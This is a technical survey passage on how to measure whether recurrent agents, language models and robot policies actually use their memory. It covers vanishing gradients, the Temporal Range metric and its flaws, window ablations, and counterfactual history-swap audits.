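$$\frac{\partial E_t}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial E_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-k}}\,\frac{\partial^+ h_{t-k}}{\partial \theta}.$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the parameters at step $t-k$, and the middle one is the same product of Jacobians as before. If that product is tiny at the lag of the road sign, the terms for recent steps far outweigh the term that would train the network to store the sign. A trained agent's parameters no longer change, so it doesn't need this signal and can have an excellent memory even if its gradients vanish.

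*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) describes a general case of a memory that persists even though its gradient vanishes. The example network has two attractors, states that draw in all nearby states, and it stores one bit indefinitely by settling into one of them. Any small disturbance dies out over time, and so does the gradient. Training can still produce this kind of memory, for instance by using delays short enough that the gradient has not yet vanished, and the memory then works at longer delays too.

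The latch agent is a one-unit version. Its state settles near ±0.96, where the slope of tanh is about 0.083. The weight on the old state is 2, so each step multiplies the derivative by about 0.166. After 100 steps, the derivative of the final state with respect to the state just after the cue is about $10^{-78}$. The derivative with respect to the cue itself is even smaller, about $3 \times 10^{-80}$, because the cue pushes the unit close to its limit on arrival. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent numbers below about $10^{-45}$, so it would return exactly zero. Yet changing the cue from +1 to −1 moves the final state from 0.96 to −0.96 and reverses the action. The agent's average lag, weighted by the derivatives, is 0.2 steps.

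The gradient is reliable for the other three small agents. The leaky agent is linear, so its profile is $0.9^k$ for changes of any size, and the average lag is

$$\frac{\sum_k k\,0.9^k}{\sum_k 0.9^k} = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 9.$$

The average of 4.3 steps for this agent's memory capacity is lower because capacity depends on the square of the influence, $0.81^k$. The hoarding agent's derivatives are zero at every lag above 0, which correctly shows that it ignores its stored observations. The wall-following agent's derivatives are also zero, because a gradient holds all later observations fixed and so measures only the direct effect of an earlier observation on the action.

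### When a small gradient does imply a small effect

A small derivative limits the effect of a large change in input only if it stays small all the way from one input to the other. The latch agent's derivative does not stay small between its two cues, +1 and −1. At a cue of exactly 0, the state remains 0, the slope of tanh is 1, and every step doubles the derivative, which reaches $3 \times 2^{100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{30}$. All of the cue's effect comes from an extremely narrow region around 0, which is missed by measuring the derivative only at +1 and −1. Pascanu and colleagues identified such crossings between attractors as a sufficient condition for gradients to explode.

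*Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2019) separates the two cases by how much a single step can stretch the distance between two states. If every step shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor, the gradients vanish and the memory fades too, because under a constant input all states converge to one point. A network with several attractors has to stretch some distances, as the latch agent does near 0.

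*The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) bounds the influence of past inputs for networks that always contract. If each step multiplies distances between states by at most $\rho < 1$, and $K$ and $M$ bound the derivatives of the input and readout stages, the coefficient of a random shock at lag $k$ in the network's forecast is at most $MK\rho^k$. The leaky agent reaches this bound, with $\rho = 0.9$ and $M = K = 1$. Because of the bound, when the influence of the past on the series being forecast falls off as a power of the lag, $\rho$ must approach 1 for the forecast error to keep shrinking. An experimenter could therefore treat gradient decay as a limit on memory after showing that the network contracts everywhere, but decay along a few recorded episodes is not enough to establish that limit.

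Integrated gradients are an attempt to deal with flat regions. The method, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$, a property called completeness. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains that the method is appealing because a plain gradient is taken only at the end of the path, where the output may have flattened out, while the integral also covers the stretch where the output changes.

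For the latch agent with baseline −1 and input +1, the exact integral is 1.92, the full change in the final state. A computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over sample points, but almost all of the integral comes from a region roughly $10^{-30}$ wide. A sum over the midpoints of 1,000 equal intervals misses this region and returns practically zero. Checking completeness would reveal the error, but this requires running the agent on both cues, which already shows whether the cue matters.

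### Large gradients without usable memory

A gradient can also be large when the agent can no longer tell very different inputs apart. Suppose an agent sees a brightness between 0 and 1 and stores it. At every later step it doubles its state and drops the whole-number part, and in the end it turns north if the state is below one half. After 100 steps, the derivative of the state with respect to the brightness is about $10^{30}$, and the turn depends only on the 101st binary digit of the brightness. But brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.7 both lead to a state of 0.4 after one step, and the two histories are identical from then on. If all brightness levels are equally likely, the final state gives no information about whether the cue was in the dark or bright half of the range.

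An agent is chaotic if tiny differences between its states grow exponentially. A network's Lyapunov exponents are the average exponential rates, per step, at which small differences grow or shrink over a long run. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) relates these exponents to gradients, which explode when an exponent is positive, vanish when it is negative, and roughly keep their size when it is near zero. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that if a network's states converge to a chaotic attractor, the Jacobians between states far apart in time grow exponentially for almost every starting point. Ribeiro and colleagues found chaos in an LSTM with only two units, over a range of weight sizes.

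A large gradient means that earlier inputs affect the action, but it doesn't show that the agent can use them for anything. Testing whether it can requires a probe, or a change to the earlier inputs that is large enough to be meaningful in the task.

### Vanishing saliency in trained networks

Trained networks fail in a similar way to the artificial latch agent. Researchers who use gradients to explain a network's decisions call the size of the derivative with respect to an input that input's saliency. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs to sort 100-step sequences into two classes. Each sequence was random noise, but in one block of steps they added 1 to some features for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They then compared the saliency with the block's known location, using an overlap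 score from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

When the informative block covered steps 30 to 70, the LSTM classified 98.6 percent of the sequences correctly, so it must have used information at least 30 steps old, but its saliency overlap was 0.000. With the block at the end, accuracy was 100 percent and the overlap was 0.019. With the block at the start, the LSTM was near chance, so its zero overlap there can't be used to judge the method. A modified LSTM that could attend directly to earlier inputs had an overlap of 0.124 on the middle block, which is still low, but the direct path clearly made the old inputs show up in the gradient.

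The same paper includes a more realistic test, in which an LSTM had to identify which task a person had performed from brain scans recorded during the task and a rest period after it. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70 percent of the LSTM's most salient features came from that period. Removing the most salient tenth of its features reduced the LSTM's accuracy by only 2 percent. Removing the tenth that was most salient for the attention-based network reduced the same LSTM's accuracy by 6 percent. The LSTM had relied on earlier inputs that were not among the most salient according to its own gradients.

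A 2021 follow-up, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, used a different training procedure that made informative features detectable in an LSTM wherever they occurred in the sequence. This helps when training a new network, but it cannot correct the measurement of an existing agent, because retraining produces a different agent.

Wang and colleagues found that other networks, trained to play video games, had value estimates that were sensitive to old screens although the current screen showed everything relevant. They measured this with recall density, each past screen's share of the total gradient of the value estimates. The pattern appeared in all seven memory architectures they tested, including a transformer, even though a direct connection around the memory let each agent ignore it.

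Besides corrupting single frames, Wang and colleagues shuffled the first few observations of recorded episodes, which also changed the agents' value estimates and actions. Each shuffled frame was ordinary, so the layers that process single images could not have caused these changes. The agents had rarely or never encountered such histories in training, so ordinary variations in the past could have a smaller effect. But the result shows that the spread-out gradients reflected a real dependence on irrelevant history.

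### Temporal Range

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues condense the influence profile into one number, called Temporal Range. For a window of $T$ observations, let $J_{s,t}$ be the Jacobian of the output at step $s$ with respect to the observation at an earlier step $t$. They average its size over all later outputs, and use the result to weight the distance from each observation to the end of the window:

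$$w_t = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\lVert J_{s,t}\rVert, \qquad \hat\rho_T = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

They justify the formula with axioms for linear maps that have a single output, $L(x) = \sum_t B_tx_t$. The calibration axiom requires a map that uses only the observation from $k$ steps back to score $k$. The averaging axiom requires the sum of two maps that use different steps to score the average of their scores, weighted by magnitude. These axioms are meant to give the average lag with weights $\lVert B_t\rVert$. A parallel set of axioms produces the unnormalized sum $\sum_t\lVert B_t\rVert(T-t)$. In that set, a map that uses only the step $k$ back scores $\lVert B\rVert k$, adding maps that use different steps adds their scores, and multiplying a map by a constant multiplies its score by the constant's absolute value.

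As printed, the averaging axiom contradicts the formula because it weights two maps only by the constants in front of them and ignores the maps' own sizes. For example, adding a map of size 2 at lag 1 to a map of size 1 at lag 2 gives 1.5 under the axiom but 4/3 under the formula. Requiring both maps to have size 1 before they are multiplied by the constants removes the contradiction. With or without this fix, the normalized score stays the same if all the outputs are multiplied by one constant or the units of all the inputs are changed.

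Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues applied the formula to trained agents, using the derivatives at the inputs each agent actually meets. They compared a GRU, an LSTM and two less common designs: Long Expressive Memory (LEM), a recurrent network built to keep its gradients stable over many steps, and LinOSS, a state-space model based on oscillations. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. The tasks were Copy-k, Repeat First and three forms of CartPole: the ordinary one, a "stateless" one that hides the positions, and a noisy version of the stateless one. Several of these tasks come from *POPGym* (2023), a collection of 15 partially observable environments. As a behavioural check, they also rebuilt the state at every step from only the last $m$ observations, for $m$ from 1 to 64 in powers of two.

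Each cell below gives the Temporal Range in steps, the return with the full history (scaled from 0 to 1), and the window at which the agent scored best.

| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 / 0.99 / 4 | 1.9 / 1.00 / 1 | 9.6 / 0.96 / 1 | 12.4 / 0.91 / 64 |
| Stateless CartPole | 12.5 / 0.89 / 8 | 4.4 / 1.00 / 8 | 13.7 / 0.93 / 16 | 12.5 / 0.80 / 16 |
| Noisy stateless CartPole | 12.3 / 0.53 / 16 | 9.8 / 0.49 / 16 | 15.3 / 0.41 / 16 | 14.2 / 0.47 / 8 |
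| Repeat First | 17.8 / 0.54 / 1 | 3.7 / 0.36 / 8 | 12.5 / 1.00 / 16 | 21.2 / 0.91 / 16 |
| Copy-1 | 10.6 / 0.98 / 4 | 8.4 / 0.98 / 2 | 12.3 / 0.44 / 2 | 11.1 / 0.85 / 4 |
| Copy-3 | 12.1 / 0.82 / 16 | 7.9 / 0.95 / 8 | 17.3 / 0.39 / 4 | 13.3 / 0.46 / 4 |
| Copy-5 | 15.1 / 0.46 / 8 | 10.5 / 0.65 / 8 | 17.3 / 0.33 / 8 | 14.7 / 0.39 / 8 |
| Copy-10 | 16.6 / 0.52 / 16 | 12.2 / 0.47 / 16 | 15.9 / 0.41 / 16 | 16.7 / 0.51 / 16 |

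The paper concludes that Temporal Range is small when the agent can see everything, rises with $k$ in Copy-k, and matches the shortest window an agent needs. Temporal Range does rise with $k$ for most of the architectures, although many of the Copy-k agents had not learned the task well. Examined closely, the formula does not support the other two conclusions.

### What a perfect copier would score

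Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues prove that Temporal Range equals $k$ exactly on Copy-k, assuming the agent gives a single answer at the end of the window. In the experiments the agent answers at every step, but the formula still measures every lag from the end of the window. In Copy-1 with a window of 32, for example, the observation at step 2 affects only the answer at step 3, but it enters the average with a lag of 30 instead of 1.

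The resulting error is easy to calculate. For a perfect copier, an observation with $n$ steps left in the window affects exactly one later answer if $n \ge k$, and none otherwise. Its weight is therefore $1/n$ or 0. Multiplying each weight by its distance $n$ gives 1, so

$$\hat\rho_T = \frac{T - k}{\sum_{j=k}^{T-1} 1/j}.$$

The paper also includes a variant that uses the maximum over later outputs instead of the average. All the nonzero weights are then equal, and the score is the midpoint of the distances from $k$ to $T-1$, or $(k + T - 1)/2$. For the paper's window of 32 steps, the formulas give these values.

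| | Copy-1 | Copy-3 | Copy-5 | Copy-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copier, average | 7.7 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 18.4 |
| Perfect copier, maximum | 16 | 17 | 18 | 20.5 |
| LEM as reported, maximum | 16.0 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 17.9 |
| GRU as reported, maximum | 16.0 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 17.4 |

The maximum variant gave values close to 16 on most tasks, including 16.0 to 16.4 for all four architectures on ordinary CartPole. The paper explains this by saying that the largest Jacobian tends to be similar across tasks. A simpler explanation is that any network most sensitive to the immediately preceding observation scores exactly 16, regardless of the rest of its sensitivity profile.

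The formula also undermines the paper's measure of accuracy, the average gap between Temporal Range and $k$. On Copy-10, the GRU had the smallest gap in the comparison, 2.3 steps, while a perfect copier would have a gap of 8.4. The GRU's return was only 0.47, so its small gap does not show that Temporal Range measured its memory correctly.

On CartPole, if an agent's influence profile depends only on lag, its score is a weighted average of the perfect-copier values for different $k$, so it can't be lower than the smallest of these, 7.7. A policy that used only the observation from two steps ago would score 9.9, the same as LEM. The LSTM's score of 9.6 therefore doesn't mean that its pushes depend on inputs from about ten steps back. The formula also leaves out the current observation, so a policy with 99 percent of its sensitivity on that observation can score as high as one with none.

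The GRU's scores of 1.9, 4.4 and 3.7 are below the floor. Either its sensitivity varied greatly within the window, for example by being much higher near the end, or the calculation differed from the printed formula. On ordinary CartPole, the variation between episodes was as large as the average.

Measuring each lag from the output it affects would remove these distortions. This means averaging the size of $J_{s,s-k}$ over all outputs $s$ to get a profile value $p_k$, then reporting the average lag $\sum_k kp_k / \sum_k p_k$. On Copy-k, this average is $k$ even when the agent answers at every step. For the leaky agent, the average over lags 1 to 31 is 8.8, whereas Temporal Range gives 12.9. The full profile is more informative than either number. The paper's plots of sensitivity against steps back peak near the required lag for LEM on Copy-k, so the problem is mainly with the summary number.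 The correction would not help with the latch agent, because its derivatives are tiny.

### Range, window size and return

The window tests agree better with the rules of Copy-k than with Temporal Range. Copy-k requires a policy to use $k+1$ observations, and the smallest tested windows of at least that length are 2, 4, 8 and 16. The GRU scored best with windows of 2, 8, 8 and 16. For Copy-1, the GRU's Temporal Range of 8.4 would suggest a window of about 10.

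The largest conflict is in Repeat First, where LEM had a Temporal Range of 17.8 steps but scored best when its state came from a single observation. One observation should not be enough for this task unless it includes the agent's previous action, which would allow the copying solution. The published results do not establish whether it does. They do show that the long range was not helping, since LEM's return with its full history was a mediocre 0.54.

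The LSTM, by contrast, solved Repeat First perfectly and scored 12.5. A policy sensitive only to the first card would score 31 in a window that starts with that card. One explanation is that the LSTM held the card in a saturated state, like the latch agent, and its gradients mostly reflected the weaker effects of later cards. Swapping the first card and replaying all later inputs would test this.

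The recommendation to set the context length from the Temporal Range of a small network is based on a test with larger LEM networks. On Copy-10, the larger network scored 0.98 with the recommended window but only 0.56 with its full, continuous history. The ratio of the two scores, called "retention" in the paper, is 174 percent here. It is 201 percent for noisy stateless CartPole, where the score was 0.47 with the full history and 0.95 with the recommended window. Since the shorter window made the network much better, these figures cannot show that a short window preserves what the network does with a long history.

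Rebuilding the state may have cleared interference that builds up over a long episode. The comparison may also have mixed training and evaluation conditions. The baseline is the network's final performance in training, when agents of this type choose actions partly at random, while the windowed scores come from separate evaluation trials. Running the continuous network in the same trials would distinguish between these explanations.

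The test also compared the recommended window only with one half as long. On Copy-10, the half-length window was 9 steps and was bound to fail. A window of 11 steps would have contained everything needed, but the test included no lengths between 9 and 18. On Copy-3, the half-length window was 7 steps, which is enough in principle, and the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.84.

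## Removing or replacing the agent's past

Window tests like those above are the simplest way to intervene on an agent's past. An experimenter can also change one old observation, clear the whole state, or give the agent the memory of a different past. The less the altered run differs from the normal one, the stricter the test, because fewer things could explain a change in the agent's action.

### Cutting history to a window

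In a window ablation, the policy acts on only the last $m$ observations. For a recurrent network, the experimenter resets the state and replays those observations. For a transformer, the experimenter recomputes the stored entries from those observations, because deleting the old entries would still leave information from them in the newer ones.

One test removes everything older than the agent's last $m$ observations at once, while keeping those observations and the network's parameters fixed. If the agent scores as well as before, $m$ observations are enough for that score. Its used horizon may still be longer than $m$, because older information can change its actions without changing its reward. Measuring the used horizon requires comparing the agent's actions with and without the older information.

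Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, make this comparison for language models. Let $q(v \mid x_{t:T})$ be the probability a model gives to the next token $v$ after reading only tokens $t$ to $T$. Their measure, Effective Remembrance, is

$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \left| q(v \mid x_{0:T}) - q(v \mid x_{t:T}) \right|.$$

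It is 0 if dropping everything before $t$ makes no difference, and 1 if the two predictions have nothing in common.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested recurrent models, including a Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. On texts of 8,192 tokens, dropping only the earliest tokens changed this model's predictions a great deal. This sensitivity was a malfunction rather than a sign of good memory. Models that depended heavily on the earliest tokens also predicted badly beyond their training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute both problems to states that the models had never reached in training. They trained the models for 500 more steps, starting each text from the final state of another text instead of from zeros. The models then predicted well on long texts, and the first tokens no longer had excessive influence.

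For such a model, the unusual condition is the full history rather than a short window starting from zeros. This may also be why the larger LEM network did better on Copy-10 with a window. For the blind navigators, the window was the unusual condition.

Transformers can also fail a window test for a reason unrelated to forgetting. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that the perplexity of a Llama-2 language model, a measure of its prediction error, surged when the model could attend only to a window of recent tokens. Putting four linebreaks before the latest 1,020 tokens reduced the error to about the same level as putting the text's first four tokens there. Linebreaks contain no information about the text, so forgetting cannot explain the surge. Attention weights must add up to 1, and when no token is relevant, the model puts the excess weight on the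 first few tokens, which act as a "sink". *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes newer designs with a gate that lets attention return nothing, which removes the need for a sink. A transformer agent without this gate might fail a window test even on a task that requires only the present observation.

One remedy is to train a second agent under the same limit, as Wijmans and colleagues did, but that agent may use its recent observations differently from the first.

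### Changing one past observation

Researchers can blank or replace a single observation while keeping the rest of the history fixed. If the agent's action changes, that observation matters in that context. But the action may stay the same only because another observation contains the same information.

Blanking one observation at a time can make an agent appear to ignore its past when it receives the same information more than once. Suppose the latch agent receives its +1 cue at steps 1 and 5, with zeros at all other steps. Blanking either cue alone changes nothing, because the other still makes the state positive. Only blanking both removes the answer. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since 20 observations have more than a million subsets, but blanking longer and longer blocks would find this case.

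The result also depends on what replaces the original input. If the experimenter changes the second cue to −1 instead of blanking it, the state becomes negative and the answer reverses. The same happens in the original single-cue task if a −1 replaces any one of the zeros. By that test, the answer depends on every step of the delay, even though a −1 never occurs during the delay in that task.

In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied Octo-Small, a robot policy that reads an instruction, the current camera image and the previous one. They replaced the activations computed from the previous image with the corresponding ones from another episode. Octo-Small's actions are partly random, so even replacing the activations with an identical copy shifted the action by about 0.15 on their scale. They subtracted this noise from every result.

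Replacing the activations at the network's first layer shifted the action by 0.356 when the current image was intact and by 0.481 when it was blacked out. The policy therefore reacts to the previous image in both cases, and about a third more strongly when it has no current one. This is weaker than Liao and Cao's conclusion that the policy uses the past only as a fallback when the present image fails. Some of the reaction may also come from the mismatch between the replacement and the current image, which show different scenes. Replacing the activations from the seventh layer on had little effect, perhaps because earlier layers had already copied what they needed.

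Liao and Cao also searched their data for moments when the current image was naturally obstructed, and found at most 3 in 250 pairs of images (1.2 percent). An agent that relied on memory only at such moments would perform almost as well on average without it. If the outcome depended on memory in 1.2 percent of episodes, removing memory would lower the success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 1.8 points in a test of 800 episodes where about half succeed.

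### Clearing or rebuilding the state

Clearing the agent's state in the middle of an episode removes everything it has stored but leaves the current observation and the environment unchanged. If the agent then behaves differently, this shows that it needs something in its state, but not what it needs. The change may also be a reaction to the empty state, which the agent normally encounters only at the start of an episode. The agent is comparable to a memoryless one only briefly, because its state fills up again as the episode continues.

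In *MemJev*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by rebuilding the state or filling it selectively. MemJev is a vision-language model that selects subgoals, such as which cup to lift, for a separate robot policy that sees only the current scene. It can attend to the last eight camera frames, and older frames can affect its choice only through a fixed-size recurrent state. Park and colleagues tested it on 16 simulated tasks with 50 episodes each. The tasks involve counting repeated actions, tracking hidden objects ("permanence"), identifying objects or places from earlier events ("reference"), and imitating a demonstrated movement.

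| Success, percent | All tasks | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal state | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| State rebuilt from the last eight frames | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| New model trained with eight frames only | 38.2 | 41.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 |
| Demonstration video not stored | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
| Only the demonstration video stored | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
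| State taken from another episode | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |

The first row averages three runs and the others are single runs, but the differences are much too large for this to matter. In the run that Park and colleagues compared episode by episode, 259 episodes succeeded only with the normal state and 18 only with the rebuilt state.

Rebuilding the state lowered success by 30.5 points, but a model trained from the start with eight frames was only 19.1 points below normal. The 11.4-point difference probably arose because training had not prepared the original model for a rebuilt state. This lack of preparation accounts for half of the 51-point drop in the counting tasks. There is no sign of it in the permanence tasks, where the original model with a rebuilt state and the model trained with eight frames performed about equally.

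The results of the selective tests are harder to explain as general disruption, because performance on each kind of task fell most when the state lacked the frames that task should depend on. Leaving the demonstration video out of the state did not hurt performance on the counting tasks, which have no such video. Storing nothing after the video ruined counting but hardly affected imitation.

One result still suggests that removing the stored video left the model with an unfamiliar state. Imitation fell to 10.5 percent without the video, compared with 26.0 percent when the state was rebuilt from the last eight frames, even though rebuilding discards more. A state full of the robot's own actions, with no demonstration before them, would be new to the model. Early in an episode, the last eight frames also include the end of the video, which could explain part of the difference.

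Park and colleagues also grouped decisions by the time since the video ended. After 51 to 65 seconds, MemJev chose the correct subgoal 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 30.6 percent for the rebuilt state. MemJev receives a frame every 0.8 seconds, so the video had ended at least about 64 frames earlier. Grouping results by delay links an intervention's effect to a particular lag, which an average over whole episodes cannot do.

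### Swapping in the memory of another past

Replacing MemJev's state with one from another episode of the same task lowered success on counting to 42.0 percent, a much smaller drop than rebuilding caused. The replacement came from the corresponding point in the other episode, so its count was probably often right. Where success did fall, the rate does not show whether the robot followed the other episode's memory or was merely disrupted by it.

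A strict history swap requires two pasts that could have led to exactly the same present but call for different actions. The experimenter gives the agent the memory of one past and then the memory of the other, keeping the observation, the environment and the random numbers fixed. Any difference in the action must then come from the memory. If each action is also the one that the remembered past calls for, the agent is using the memory's content correctly.

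*Chameleon* (2026) comes close to this design. It describes a robot policy that stores earlier events as separate traces. In one task the robot adds several seasonings, and the scene does not show which steps it has completed. With its stored history intact, the robot's choice followed the relevant trace 93 percent of the time. When the experimenters replaced that trace with one for a different step, the choice followed the replacement 87 percent of the time. Removing the relevant trace lowered the figure to 40 percent, while removing only irrelevant traces left it at 90 percent.

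The same paper measures errors in choosing an object or step separately from errors in handling objects. Across three tasks, a version without memory completed some valid manipulation in 64.8 percent of trials, but chose the right object or step in only 20.4 percent of those. The full policy completed a valid manipulation in 86.1 percent of trials and chose correctly in 80.8 percent of those. Memory therefore mainly improved the choice, which readers could not tell from the overall success rates of 17.6 percent without memory and 71.3 percent with it.

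Applied to the small agents from earlier, the interventions give these results for the final action.

| Agent | Window of 10 observations | State cleared halfway | State swapped for the opposite cue's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch | no answer | no answer | opposite answer |
| Hoarding | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Wall-following | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The swap immediately reveals the latch agent's memory, although its derivative with respect to the cue was about $10^{-80}$. Clearing is less informative because it sets the state to exactly 0, where it stays unless noise pushes it to an arbitrary answer that looks as confident as usual. None of the tests changes the hoarding agent's behavior, because it never acts on what it stores. The wall-following agent gives the same results, even though the cue does determine where it goes.

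### The Counterfactual Memory Audit

In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested robot policies with a strict history swap that they call the Counterfactual Memory Audit. In their main task, Put Back, a robot takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. Both trays are empty by then, so the camera image does not show which tray the block came from.

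For each pair, Zhang and colleagues use the task's ordinary movements to generate two histories that start from different trays and end in the same situation. They keep a pair only if every input apart from the memory is identical, including the images, joint positions, instruction, recent actions and internal clocks. They may not select pairs by their results. The frozen policy then acts once with each memory, using the same random seed.

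The audit asks whether the action changes, whether it changes towards the right tray, whether this brings the block closer to that tray, and whether the result holds in every pair. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the actions the policy chooses with the two memories. Let $Y_w(A)$ be +1 if action $A$ heads for the tray that is right after history $w$, −1 if it heads for the other tray, and 0 if the direction is unclear. The score for choice is

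$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Y_0(A_0) + Y_1(A_1)\right].$$

A policy that always chooses correctly scores 1. A policy that goes to the same tray with either memory is right half the time and scores 0. If $V_w(A)$ is the block's progress towards the right tray, the physical benefit of the matching memory over the other one is

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_0(A_0) - V_0(A_1) + V_1(A_1) - V_1(A_0)\right].$$

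A pair is fully reliable only if both memories lead to their own tray with every random seed.

Zhang and colleagues audited Mem-0, a policy that stores past observations in a memory bank. In a second task, Swap, the robot exchanges two identical blocks among three trays. They tested a later move in this task, after the robot had lifted a block but before it had chosen an empty tray. In ordinary episodes, Mem-0 succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts at Put Back and 19 of 20 at Swap.

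| | Put Back | Later Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Average size of the change | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Choice score $F$ | 0.529 | 0 |
| Physical benefit $U$ | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

The change in action was slightly larger on Swap, where both memories always led to the same tray, than on Put Back, where they usually led to different trays. Measuring only the size of the change would have ranked the two tasks in the wrong order.

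The count of fully reliable pairs is a strict measure, because a Put Back pair requires six correct decisions, one for each combination of two memories and three seeds. A policy with an independent 95 percent chance of getting each decision right would pass on only about 47 of 64 pairs. Mem-0's errors were also concentrated at one target. It chose correctly 11.5 percent of the time when the block belonged there, and 86.5 to 97.9 percent of the time for the other three targets. If the pairs cover the four targets evenly, half of them include that target, which could account for most of the 44 failures.

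#### Controls

Other differences between two histories, such as the robot's route, might also influence its choice, so Zhang and colleagues varied the route while keeping the original tray the same. The robot chose correctly 75.3 percent of the time on one route and 75.7 percent on the other, and a statistical test confirmed that any difference was within limits fixed beforehand. To check the scoring, they also tested a controller that knew the right tray, which scored $F = 1$ in all 48 pairs. Reusing one action for both memories gave $F = 0$.

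Zhang and colleagues also found the audited type of decision in 86 of 96 ordinary episodes, without intervention. They classed 52 of the choices as correct, 22 as ambiguous and 12 as wrong. However, they could not exactly reproduce the 24 Swap pairs in ordinary episodes, so Mem-0's failure on those pairs may depend partly on how the experimenters constructed them.

#### What happens when the robot continues

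The audit scores only the next short sequence of commands. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the stored history during ordinary Put Back episodes and let the robot finish. Mem-0 succeeded in 47 of 48 runs with a reconstruction of its own history. With the history of an episode that had the opposite target, it failed all 48 runs, each time going to the other episode's target. A second policy, BridgeVLA++, succeeded in all 48 runs with its own history, but with the opposite history it went to the other episode's target in every run.

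This is much stronger evidence that memory guides the policies than 20 reliable pairs out of 64. Timing explains part of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Mem-0's history early in the episode, its next movements never showed a clear direction, but in all 24 runs it later went to the target given by the replacement history. All 96 of BridgeVLA++'s actions in the original audit were ambiguous too. Measuring only the next action would miss a decision that comes later, as with the robot arm that holds two bits while it waits.

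Clearing Mem-0's memory bank had a weaker effect than swapping it for another episode's. After clearing, about a fifth to a quarter of the runs still succeeded. The share of runs that moved first towards the other episode's target was lower than after the swap, by 58 percentage points when the intervention came early and 67 when it came late. The content of the new memory therefore had an effect beyond the disturbance of replacing the old one.

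Mem-0's bank contains up to 30 recent observations and one longer-lasting entry called the anchor, which takes up 4,096 bytes. After the bank is cleared, the policy creates a new anchor from whatever it sees next. In 36 Swap episodes, Zhang and colleagues cleared the bank, let the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands, and then restored either nothing, the original anchor or the entire earlier history. The robot succeeded in 6 episodes with nothing restored, 20 with the original anchor and 20 with the entire history, compared with 26 without any disturbance. The recent observations had already refilled by the time of the repair, so only the original anchor was missing. Success on Swap therefore depends on the anchor, even though exchanging memories at the later move never changed the robot's choice.

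#### The physical robot

Zhang and colleagues repeated the audit on a real two-armed robot after retraining Mem-0 for it. The robot completed only 9 of 32 Put Back attempts, and in 5 of those 9 it put the block in the wrong place. In another task, where it had to select an object it had seen lifted, it completed 10 attempts and chose the wrong object in 5.

These results are consistent with the robot guessing, but they are weak evidence about memory. The robot selected no target in more than half of the attempts, and its operators knew the conditions when they assigned the labels. Changing the random seed moved the joints almost nine times as much as swapping the memory (0.0674 against 0.0076 radians). Repeating an attempt with the same recorded beginning did not reliably reproduce even the direction of movement.

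### Moving the agent instead of its memory

The audit gives the robot the same position and surroundings for both histories, which by design removes any memory stored in them. It would therefore detect no memory in the wall-following agent, whose memory is the lane it is in. To reveal that memory, an experimenter has to move the agent to the other lane without changing its internal state. The agent then turns the other way.

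Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, tested simulated robots without internal memory in a maze with two junctions in a row and four destinations. Two green markers in the first corridor indicated where to go. An evolutionary algorithm selected the robots' network weights. The best one reached the right destination in 71.7 percent of trials. It moved towards each marker as it passed, and its position and heading 40 centimetres before the first junction predicted its destination with 84 percent accuracy.

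Carvalho and Nolfi then moved robots to positions that normally led to a different destination. The robot without internal memory went to the new destination in 98 percent of cases. So did a robot whose internal units kept some of their previous activity but were not connected to one another. The best robot with recurrent connections returned to its original course in 60 percent of cases, so it had also stored something about the markers internally.

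The robot's internal memory was short. When Carvalho and Nolfi held the robot in the new position for one second (20 network updates), it recovered in only 20 percent of cases. When they held it for three seconds, it never recovered. The displacement test separated the two forms of memory and roughly showed how long the internal memory lasted, although holding the robot still may have disrupted its internal state.

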